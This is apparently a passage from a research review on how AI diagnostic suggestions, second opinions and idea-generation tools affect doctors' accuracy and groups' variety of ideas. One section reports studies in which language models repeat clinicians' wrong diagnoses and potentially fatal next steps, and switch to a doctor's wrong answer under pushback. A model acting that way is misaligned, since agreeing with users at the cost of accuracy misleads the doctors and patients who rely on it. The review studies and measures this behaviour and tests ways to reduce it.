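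Adapting advice may also be harder in diagnosis than in treatment. A doctor can choose a dose of fluid between two suggested amounts, but can't compromise between diagnoses of cellulitis and a blood clot in the same way. The closest equivalent is to reject the AI's diagnosis but still order the test that would rule it out. Researchers who record only the final diagnosis would count that as ignoring the advice, even if the test found something important.

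Giving physicians options to consider seems to have discouraged them from adapting the plans. Physicians who saw the options chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without AI, and were about as likely to do so when the options were poor as when they were good. They also chose plans close to the listed ones somewhat less often, though this drop could be due to chance. With two or three plans to choose from, physicians may have focused on comparing them instead of thinking about the patient.

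However, neither this experiment nor the radiology one shows that a list is worse than a bare single answer. The differences, 8 points in intensive care and 2.5 points in radiology, were not statistically significant. It is more certain that offering several options did not protect doctors from bad advice, although such protection is one of the main reasons for offering them.

### When all the options are acceptable

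Lists can be more persuasive than single suggestions. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American doctors two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory painkiller instead. In the other, the doctor was about to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon and could also start a new anti-inflammatory drug. Half of the doctors saw one alternative to the existing plan, and the rest saw at least two.

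Doctors chose an alternative in 62.1% of decisions when they saw several and 44.0% when they saw one (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.09 to 3.30). The effect was larger for the opioid, where the share rose from 30.5% to 56.4%. Two alternatives were enough to raise that share, which was 55% with two, 59% with three and 55% with four.

This contradicts a well-known experiment that Redelmeier and the psychologist Eldar Shafir published in 1995. They used an earlier version of the hip case and found that doctors were 19 points less likely to start a drug when they had two to choose from than when they had one. They concluded that a difficult choice leads people to stay with the existing plan. Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, notes that other researchers had cited the 1995 paper 622 times. The new trial, which Collins worked on, was larger, drew on doctors from 46 states and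 added the second case. A 2006 attempt to reproduce the original result had also failed.

Several alternatives may have worked better because the extra drugs were all of the same type. A doctor who sees two anti-inflammatories and one opioid may take the larger number as a hint to prescribe an anti-inflammatory. Researchers saw something similar in the fault-tree experiments when they split one branch into two. If only the number of options mattered, though, four anti-inflammatories should have been more persuasive than two.

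The trial does not show that longer lists lead to better decisions. Altinger and colleagues designed the cases so that every option was reasonable, and told the doctors there was no single right answer. Encouraging doctors to leave their existing plan can do little harm in those circumstances. If the AI had listed two bad alternatives, the same effect could have drawn doctors away from a good plan.

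### When a list becomes a menu

A list broadens an expert's thinking when it leads them to look for evidence they would otherwise have missed, but it limits them to the options listed when they simply pick one. The same list could have either effect, depending on what the expert can do after reading it.

The GPs in the British trial of early lists still had the whole consultation ahead of them. Their list was in random order and gave no reasons, so they had to ask the patient more questions to decide between the diseases on it. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues already had all the evidence they would get. Their list was in order of likelihood and they had to name one disease, so it isn't surprising that many chose the first. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in many other ways and the GPs' list always contained the right diagnosis.

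Whether it pays to look beyond the first item depends on how often the first item is right. Suppose a doctor chooses only from a ranked list. Let *T* be the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is right and *C* the list's coverage, so that the right diagnosis is lower on the list in a share *C* − *T* of cases. If the doctor finds it in a fraction *q* of those cases, but abandons a right first diagnosis in a fraction *r* of the cases where there is one, looking further improves accuracy when

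*q*(*C* − *T*) > *rT*

In the radiology experiment, *T* was 65% and *C* was 80%, so *q* had to be more than 4.3 times *r*. For example, a doctor who abandoned 10% of the right first diagnoses would have to find the right diagnosis in more than 43% of the cases where it was lower on the list. On the difficult cases in the earlier Google study, the model put the right diagnosis first 29.2% of the time and somewhere on the list 59.1% of the time, so *q* only had to match *r*. If a newer model had a *T* of 90% and a *C* of 97%, *q* would have to be about 13 times *r*.

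A ranked list is therefore most useful on hard cases, where the model's first answer is often wrong and one of its other answers is often right. On easier cases, a doctor who takes the alternatives seriously has more to lose than to gain, unless a quick test can settle the matter. This calculation leaves out the doctor's ability to think of diseases that are not on the list, which was the only way to reach the right diagnosis in 4 of the 20 radiology cases.

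Some changes to the list might encourage doctors to think beyond it. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories, so that doctors compare equally specific possibilities instead of weighing one named disease against a vague remainder. An AI model could do this by dividing "something else" into problems with the blood vessels, the joints, the nerves and so on. In memory research, seeing some items from a list often makes the others harder to recall, but Lehmer and Bäuml note that people recall more when they see the names of the items' categories. A heading such as "blood vessels" might therefore remind a doctor of a clot even if the model hasn't listed one. A trial could compare such headings with an ordinary list on cases where the model had missed the right diagnosis.

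## Second opinions and the need for independence

A doctor who reaches a diagnosis and then asks an AI model about it is asking for a second opinion. Doctors have long asked each other for second opinions, and researchers have measured how often these change a diagnosis and, in some fields, how often the new diagnosis is correct. A second opinion is most useful when the person giving it makes different mistakes from the person asking. AI models make some of the same mistakes as doctors, and they tend to repeat what the doctor has just told them.

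### How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis

When primary care clinicians refer a patient, the diagnosis usually changes, mostly by becoming more precise. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after referral to an academic medical centre. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and was distinctly different in 21%.

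Diagnoses in ordinary appointments are wrong much less often than this, because clinicians refer the hard cases. Naessens, one of the researchers, made this point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed study says*, noting that the patients' conditions had been serious enough to merit another look. Some referred patients have no diagnosis for a second doctor to overturn. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 15% of 173 patients had one when they were referred.

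Patients who seek a second opinion themselves are also unusual, since many already doubt the first one. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, reviewed 33 studies of such patients. The second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. Among patients with lung cancer, the two opinions differed on 9% of diagnoses but 37% of treatment recommendations. None of the 33 studies had a control group, and none checked whether second opinions had unintended consequences.

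The rate also depends on the disease. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* found diagnostic changes important enough to alter treatment in 13 of 120 cases, ranging from 1 in 30 for bowel cancer to 5 in 30 for head and neck cancer. Doctors disagree more about back and neck pain. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, the first and second diagnoses matched for only 53% of 485 patients. Surgeons had diagnosed 99 of these patients with an irritated nerve root in the neck, and the second opinion confirmed it in 36. For many of the others, the second opinion was muscle pain.

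### How often the change is right

A different diagnosis is an improvement only if it is correct, and researchers can't always tell whether it is. Bokov and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which researchers sometimes couldn't determine which of two opinions was more accurate. Second opinions on imaging are easier to study because surgery, tissue samples or later scans often show the correct diagnosis.

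In imaging, when two readers disagree, the second is usually right. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* cites three studies in which the second reading was better in 83%, 84% and 94% of the disagreements that researchers could check. The largest study covered 7,465 brain and spine scans and found clinically important disagreements in 7.7%. If the second reader was right in 84% of all those disagreements, always following the second reader would have corrected about 6.5 readings in every 100 and worsened at most 1.2.

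However, the second readers in these studies were often specialists checking the work of less specialised colleagues, so the results partly reflect the second readers' greater expertise. In *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology*, for example, specialists at a cancer centre disagreed with 37.9% of 153 reports from other institutions. A second reader with the same training as the first might correct fewer errors. But specialists don't always do better. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* describes a study of 485,661 chest X-rays in which chest specialists and other radiologists had similar overall error rates, although the other radiologists made more seemingly obvious mistakes.

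Second opinions also helped in a Chinese study of pathology, *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*. Staff at 41 centres interpreted stains that guide the treatment of breast cancer. Single readings matched the reference answer 80.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for readings that included a second opinion. On one difficult sample, second opinions cut the error rate from 83% to 46%, a large improvement that still left nearly half of the readings wrong.

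Breast cancer screening is a cleaner test of what another reader adds, because the readers can have similar training and work without seeing each other's answers. Hartigan and colleagues cite a study in which additional independent readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of cancers found. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined the separate judgments of several radiologists using simple rules, such as calling a woman back for more tests if most of them would. The combined judgments caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

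How much a second radiologist adds depends on whether the two miss the same cancers. Suppose each misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same cancers, the second reading finds nothing new.

### What shared errors cost

The same reasoning applies to a doctor who consults an AI model. In the earlier example, the doctor was right 70% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, and because their errors were independent, both were wrong in 4.5 of 100 cases. Suppose their accuracy stays the same but they tend to fail on the same patients, so both are wrong in 12 of 100 cases. The AI can then correct the doctor less often, but it also misleads the doctor less often.

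| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5 | 67 |
| Only the AI right | 25.5 | 18 |
| Only the doctor right | 10.5 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 4.5 | 12 |
| Gain if the doctor accepts 40% of corrections and 10% of misleading answers | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Gain if the doctor accepts 40% of both | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With helpful adoption of 0.4 and harmful adoption of 0.1, the gain falls from about 9 points to about 7. The value of 0.4 is realistic because, in the study by Huang and colleagues, junior specialists who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases after seeing the model's answer.

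As the last row shows, a doctor who accepts good and bad advice equally often gains 6 points either way, since only the accuracy gap matters. Independence creates more disagreements, which help only a doctor with some ability to tell which answer is better.

For a doctor who does have that ability, independence can matter more than the AI's accuracy. With the same adoption rates, an AI that was right only 73% of the time but made independent errors would help as much as the 85% AI that shares the doctor's errors. A hospital that compared them on accuracy alone would wrongly expect the 85% AI to help its doctors much more.

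Shared errors on this scale are plausible. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working without AI had also been wrong in at least two-thirds of the readings that the model got wrong, compared with 80% in this example. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives two reasons to expect some overlap. The first is that some cases are hard for everyone. In a mammogram study the paper cites, the lesions that radiologists struggled with were also difficult for AI. The second is that a language model learns largely from text that people wrote, so it may pick up the same shortcuts that mislead doctors.

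Software engineers once hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, assuming the versions would fail independently. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1980s experiment that ran 27 such versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Measuring the overlap in errors is simple in principle but takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital have its clinicians and the model diagnose the same patients separately, then count how often both are wrong. In their invented example, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. Independent errors would coincide in about 0.7% of cases, but here they coincide in 1.5% (15 cases), about twice as often. Because so few cases involve both being wrong, the hospital would need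 a far larger sample to be confident that errors coincide no more than 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. Even if the errors were independent, the hospital could confirm that limit only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000.

### Pooling independent diagnoses

Another way to use several opinions is to collect them separately and combine them with a formula, so that nobody can influence anyone else. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each person ranked possible diagnoses. The formula gave a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then added up the points.

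Suppose one doctor lists cellulitis and then thrombosis for the patient with the painful leg, a second lists gout and then thrombosis, and a third lists thrombosis and then cellulitis. Thrombosis gets 2 points, cellulitis 1.5 and gout 1. Thrombosis therefore comes first on the combined list, although only one of the three doctors put it first.

Individuals had the right diagnosis among their top three 62.5% of the time. Combining two people's lists raised this by 12.5 points, combining five by 17.8 points, and combining nine raised it to 85.6%. Pairs of doctors from outside the relevant specialty also did better than single specialists on cases in the specialists' own field (77.7% against 66.3%).

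When Barnett and colleagues used only each person's first choice and counted only the winning diagnosis, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points. The groups' advantage therefore doesn't come only from combined lists including more diagnoses than one person writes down. One weakness is that a person had to judge whether each answer matched the correct diagnosis. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* points out that this is slow and leaves room for disagreement, and proposes doing the matching by computer. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) found that pooling helps GPs too.

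Adding a much weaker opinion can make a group's judgment less accurate. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, groups reading spine images did better than their best member only when the members were about equally skilled, and did worse than that member when skills differed too much. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, presents work by Kurvers and colleagues and likewise recommends considering each doctor's accuracy when forming a group. Giving equal votes to a doctor and a much more accurate model could therefore produce a worse result than using the model's answer alone.

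Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, avoided this problem by giving more weight to more accurate sources. They combined doctors' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 cases from the same platform. Adding one doctor's diagnoses to a model's improved the result for every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

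A weaker doctor can improve a stronger model because the two often fail on different cases. The models left the right diagnosis out of their five suggestions in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual doctors named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, and when they did, they usually put it first. Groups of five doctors named it in 55% to 65% of those cases.

These errors were still not independent. Doctors missed the right diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases a model had missed. The published percentages imply that doctors and the best model both missed it in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. The overlap was much smaller than in the example above, but these models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model would miss fewer diagnoses, and those it still missed might be the ones doctors also find hardest.

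When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same diagnosis. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same diagnosis much more often. A second model is therefore a poorer check on the first than a doctor is, even if the second model is very accurate.

### When the model has read the doctor's answer

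All these benefits depend on the opinions being separate, but doctors often tell a model what they think before asking for its opinion. The model may then repeat their ideas as if it had reached them independently.

Everett and colleagues noticed this in transcripts from their trial, in which some doctors received GPT-4's analysis after pasting in their own answers. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case by itself before considering the doctor's answers. To see whether it had done so, the researchers sampled 29 cases in which GPT-4 had read the doctor's answers and 29 in which it had seen only the case. They compared its diagnoses with those of doctors who had answered before seeing the AI's opinion. GPT-4's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had read the doctor's answers and in 3% of the others. The overlap in recommended next steps was also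 higher when it had read the answers, at 52% compared with 24%.

The sample was small, drawn from two vignettes, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. But the difference is too large to dismiss. Doctors had little chance of noticing it, because GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and could repeat all three of the doctor's while still adding two of its own. In both workflows, about 96% of doctors said seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list, though for many of those who had answered first, the AI had repeated their own diagnoses.

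In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) then studied echoing on a much larger scale. They gave 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for 21 settings in total. In each setting, the model diagnosed every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the case. In the second, it also saw an expert's notes, which listed the right diagnosis among several others and recommended sensible next steps. In the third, the notes left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. The researchers always instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the doctor.

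The expert's notes made models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis, and the rate rose in every setting. Notes that lacked the right diagnosis made models 5.4 points less likely to include it, with a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 21 settings. Some of the improvement came from models copying the diagnosis from the notes, but Lopez and colleagues could not determine how much came from copying and how much from better reasoning.

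The average gain from sharing one's notes is almost four times the loss, but the gain comes when the doctor has already thought of the right diagnosis, and the loss comes when the doctor has missed it and most needs the model to name it. A doctor who wants to know what else the patient might have can therefore only lose by sharing an incomplete list. Sharing it may still help a doctor who wants to know which diagnosis is most likely, because the expert's notes also made every setting more likely to put the right diagnosis first.

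Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the bad next steps that clinicians rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 attempts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. The models might have suggested some of these steps even if they hadn't been shown them.

### Stubborn and agreeable models

Lopez and colleagues also tested how the models respond when a simulated doctor disagrees with them. They asked each model to choose the most likely diagnosis from its list. If it chose wrongly, the doctor argued for the right diagnosis. If it chose correctly, the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. An ideal model would always switch to the right diagnosis and never to the wrong one. The table also shows how much worse each model did when given notes that lacked the right diagnosis.

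| Model | Change in including the right diagnosis after incomplete notes | Gave in when the doctor was right | Gave in when the doctor was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | −11.7 points | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 points | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | −3.9 points | 12% | 7% |
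| GPT-5, with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA agreed with almost anything. Letting GPT-5 and Qwen3 reason for longer made them much harder to mislead, but also much harder to correct. More reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points after incomplete notes across its reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected at either of its settings.

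Doctors can't easily predict what will sway a model. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a doctor's wrong diagnosis 46% of the time when the doctor gave reasons and 17% when the doctor only stated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting the wrong diagnosis 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare statement as an authority's judgment, though they did not test this explanation.

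Simple warnings reduced the damage. In tests with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers added a statement that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning, told the model that the doctor was inexperienced, or did both. The warnings recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to incomplete notes, and the models still benefited from the expert's notes as much as before. The warnings also made models much less likely to repeat mildly or moderately harmful steps. They were less reliable for the most dangerous steps, and one warning made GPT-5 repeat more of the potentially fatal ones.

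Running the model many times also helped. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 attempts, the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated fell from 32% to 5%, while 73% of the expert's helpful steps remained. But a majority vote can't remove a suggestion that the model repeats nearly every time, and GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps after this filter.

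### What a model's agreement is worth

Agreement from a model that has not seen the doctor's answer is good evidence that the answer is right. In the example with independent errors, the doctor and the AI are both right in 59.5 of 100 cases and both wrong in 4.5. Even if they always chose the same wrong diagnosis when both were wrong, the doctor would be right in 93% of the cases where they agreed. With shared errors, this figure falls to 85%. If the AI always repeats the doctor's answer, the figure stays at 70%, the doctor's accuracy without the AI, so their agreement provides no evidence.

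Persuading a model can be equally uninformative. When a doctor and an AI disagree and one of them is right, the doctor is right in 10.5 of every 36 cases, or 29%, if their errors are independent. Suppose the doctor then argues and the AI switches to the doctor's answer. If it switches as readily as GPT-4o did, the chance that the doctor is right rises only to 30%. If it behaves like GPT-5 with reasoning, the chance rises to about 63%, because that model switched about four times as often when the doctor was right as when the doctor was wrong. These numbers are rough, since Lopez and colleagues measured the two rates on different sets of attempts and used polished arguments. Even so, an agreeable model's switch is almost no evidence that the doctor is right.

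A doctor can avoid most echoing by writing down a diagnosis, giving the model only the facts of the case in a new conversation, and comparing the two answers. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before sharing any of one's own reasoning with it, particularly with models that tend to agree with the user. The doctor can decide before reading that list, which can also protect against anchoring. Afterwards, the doctor can share the diagnosis and ask for criticism, which may be useful but is no longer an independent opinion.

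Keeping the diagnosis from the model does not make the two opinions fully independent, because the doctor usually decides which facts to include in the prompt. If the doctor never asked about recent surgery, the prompt won't mention it, whereas a colleague who saw the patient could ask.

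## When each person gets more ideas but the group gets fewer

A doctor can keep their own opinion separate from a model's by deciding before they ask it. But if their colleagues all consult the same model, they will get much the same second opinion. Each doctor may then consider more possibilities than before, while the group considers fewer.

Suppose ten experts are trying to work out why infections have risen in a hospital. Each has three ideas that no one else has, so the group has 30. They all ask the same model, which gives everyone the same two new ideas. Each expert adds both and drops one of their own. Every expert's list grows from three ideas to four, but the group's total falls from 30 to 22, made up of 20 original ideas and the model's two.

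In general, if *n* experts each adopt the same *m* ideas and drop *d* of their own, each list grows when *m* > *d* and the group's total shrinks when *nd* > *m*. If nobody drops anything, the total rises to 32, so the narrowing comes from the ideas people give up. Real experts' ideas would overlap from the start, which would make the total fall by less.

### Brainstorming groups and copied examples

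Even without chatbots, people who brainstorm aloud together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people who work alone and then pool their lists. One reason is that only one person can talk at a time. Another is social loafing, which means putting in less effort in a group than one would alone (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026, *Partnering with Generative AI*). A chatbot removes the wait to speak, but it may encourage loafing. When the model in that study rewrote people's ideas, 90% of a small sample accepted the new version without developing it further.

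Designers have a related problem called design fixation, in which they tend to copy features of an example they saw before starting. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people used the image generator Midjourney while sketching ideas. These participants often imitated parts of the AI's pictures, and their designs were less varied and less original than those of people who used Google Image Search or no aid.

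The evidence on AI and fixation is mixed, as *Inkspire* (2025) notes, perhaps partly because AI help comes in different formats. In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) had 24 people make posters with ChatGPT and with a program that showed them a grid of loosely related concepts before it drew anything. The posters made with the program were more novel and more diverse. A rough concept may leave people more to work out than a finished picture does, although the program also gave them better tools for refining their images.

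### Product ideas from students and from AI

The most detailed comparison of human and AI ideas is *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026). It uses 200 ideas that students on an MBA course wrote in 2021 and 200 from GPT-4, all for a product that college students could buy for $50 or less. The researchers asked college-age people how likely they would be to buy each product.

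GPT-4's ideas were better on average. The estimated chance of a purchase was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's, and 49% for GPT-4's when the prompt included successful ideas from earlier courses. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. The researchers measured this with software that turns each idea into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to ideas with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of student ideas averaged 0.22 and pairs of GPT-4 ideas averaged 0.41. Rewriting all the ideas with an AI model removed only 10% to 20% of the gap, so most of it came from the ideas themselves rather than their wording.

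The researchers then tried other models and several ways of getting more variety from GPT-4o. The diversity score in the table is 1 minus the average similarity.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given a random persona each time | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most diverse single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
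| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| Original GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told to make its ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate conversation | 0.452 |

Most of the later models were more diverse than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini, from January 2025, had a diversity score of only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. Telling GPT-4o to be bolder also backfired, because many of the bolder products involved scents. Variety came from giving the model different starting points, which people had supplied in the version that solved students' problems.

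The last row is closest to what happens when many people consult one model. In a long conversation, the model's earlier suggestions are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. It can't do that across separate conversations, so a hundred people who each ask for one idea may get close variations on a few ideas. Real users would word their requests differently from one another, which should make the ideas more varied, as the personas did.

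This study compared AI with people but did not test people using AI. The newest model it tested dates from February 2025, so current models may do better. Its results also give a reason not to value variety for its own sake, since people were less inclined to buy a student's idea the further it was from anything GPT-4 had proposed.

### What people do with a model's ideas

Writers who receive ideas from AI produce more similar writing. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone, another first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphor and then got help explaining it.

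Native English speakers who saw AI metaphors wrote metaphors more similar to the rest of the group's (0.457 on average) than those who worked alone (0.421). Non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied when they worked alone (0.398), but with AI metaphors their average similarity was 0.451, no longer distinguishable from the native speakers'. If the same happened in a team of experts, AI could cancel much of the benefit of recruiting people with different backgrounds. Writers who used AI only to explain their own metaphors produced metaphors about as varied as those of writers who worked alone, although their explanations became more alike.

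People who saw AI metaphors also had a reason to keep using them, because others rated their work more highly. Novelty and surprise increased mainly among the weaker metaphors. Among non-native speakers, only about the bottom fifth improved on this measure.

A second experiment had partly different results. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to write short stories and to suggest hypotheses for odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the night sky. Three people working alone proposed that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars, that a huge cloud is drifting past, and that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three answers from the model all involved dark matter moving across the galaxy. Diversity fell most when the researchers assumed that people copied such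 answers. But when the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers, their hypotheses were more diverse than those of people with no AI, and their stories were only slightly less diverse.

The two experiments' results may differ because Dong and Yakura's participants could submit a finished metaphor unchanged, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to turn an idea into an answer. The experiments also used different measures. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole answers, so differences in wording may have counted as differences in ideas. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found a result in between. As people kept working with a model, they moved away from its first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

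The effect also depends on how many people use the model. Nguyen and colleagues define a group's diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share *x* of the group uses AI, then

diversity = (1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*

where *H* is the average difference between two people who work alone, *A* the difference between two people who use AI, and *M* the difference between one of each. Suppose *H* is 0.6, *A* is 0.3 and *M* is 0.7, because AI users resemble one another but not the rest. Diversity rises from 0.60 to 0.62 when a fifth of the group uses AI, then falls to 0.575 at half and 0.30 when everyone does. The first few users bring in something new, and later ones mostly repeat it. Nguyen and colleagues saw several curves that peaked partway when their assistant drew on five models and many personas. They produced these curves by mixing answers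 from separate groups, so nobody in the study chose whether to adopt AI.

### Models that ask questions and models that make suggestions

A model can also help without supplying the answer. Maier and colleagues tested this by asking 486 online participants in Britain to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Most began with an idea of their own. GPT-4.1 then rewrote it, suggested improvements, or asked questions about it. Another group used GPT-4.1 as an ordinary chatbot, and a control group had no AI. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the final ideas.

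In the table, quality is the difference from the control group, in standard deviations. Diversity is the average distance between each idea and the centre of its group's other ideas. The last column shows how far people moved towards or away from the centre of the group's first ideas.

| Help given | Quality | Diversity of final ideas | Change from first idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 0.343 | not measured |
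| Ordinary chatbot | +0.02 | 0.378 | not measured |
| Model rewrote the idea | +0.55 | 0.309 | −0.09 |
| Model made suggestions | +0.13 | 0.333 | −0.03 |
| Model asked questions | +0.36 | 0.379 | +0.07 |

Only rewriting and questions improved quality by a statistically significant amount. Rewriting improved it more but made the ideas more alike, while answering questions made ideas more varied. One participant first proposed using a car's cameras for video calls. After learning from the model that such cameras can see in infrared, the participant proposed using them to detect threats. The question version supplied facts like this one and analogies from other fields, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions. Participants also rated their mental effort higher with questions (60 out of 100) than with rewriting (41).

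A second experiment asked 640 people for product ideas for British students. Questions again improved quality (by 0.49 standard deviations) and suggestions again did not (0.04). But this time suggestions preserved variety very well, with ideas 1.04 standard deviations more diverse than with a single rewrite, compared with 0.39 for questions. Maier and colleagues think that a product idea makes people look for a real need, so they use suggestions as inspiration instead of copying them. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

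Questions are therefore the safer choice for quality, but their effect on variety depends on the task and on what they are compared with. In the first experiment, people who chatted freely with GPT-4.1 produced ideas as varied as those of people who answered questions, and in the second their ideas were more varied. Some of this variety may have been worthless, since the researchers suspect that people who chatted freely sometimes ignored the limits of the task.

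### Experts outside medicine

All of these experiments on variety used students or paid online participants, so they are weak evidence about working experts. An engineer with 20 years of experience has more ideas to begin with and can better judge which to keep, so a model might displace fewer of the engineer's own ideas. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025), a designer with six years' experience said that she checked whether the AI's designs were practical, and that novices might choose them for their looks. But experts trained in the same field may already think alike, and a model could then add variety.

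In the largest study of experts, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers. The experiments show a similar pattern, but the cause here is probably different. Few of these scientists were asking a chatbot what to study. Most used machine learning to analyse data, and Hao, Xu and colleagues found that AI work clustered where data were plentiful.

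Evidence on chatbots' effect on science is weaker. *More of the same?* (2026) found that scientific papers increasingly repeat one another and that the largest rise coincided with the spread of AI-assisted writing, but it did not test whether AI was the cause. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found a limited effect on research as a whole so far.

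Forecasters are useful to study because events eventually show who was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Spiro concludes that the three act almost as a single source. But the figure overstates how much the models have in common, because some of the correlation comes from the questions being hard. Two forecasters who independently answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, since both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time.

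Spiro also checked whether human forecasters had moved towards the models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts shifted in the models' direction, but mostly because both were closer to the truth. The rest of the shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is weak evidence either way. These models were also much less accurate than the crowd, which gave good forecasters little reason to copy them. Newer models forecast far better, so people may follow them more.

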